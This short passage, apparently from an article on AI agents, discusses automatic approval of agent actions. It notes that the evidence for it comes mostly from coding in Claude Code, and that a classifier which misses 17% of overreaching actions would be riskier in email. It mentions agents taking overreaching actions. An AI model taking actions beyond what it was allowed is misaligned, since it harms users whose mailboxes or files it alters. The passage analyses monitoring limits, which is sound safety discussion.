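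Most of the evidence for automatic approval still comes from programming. Anthropic notes that its published results for auto mode apply to Claude Code, where developers can run tests, compare versions and restore earlier files. Email offers few such checks, so a classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions would be riskier in a mailbox than in a project with good tests and backups.
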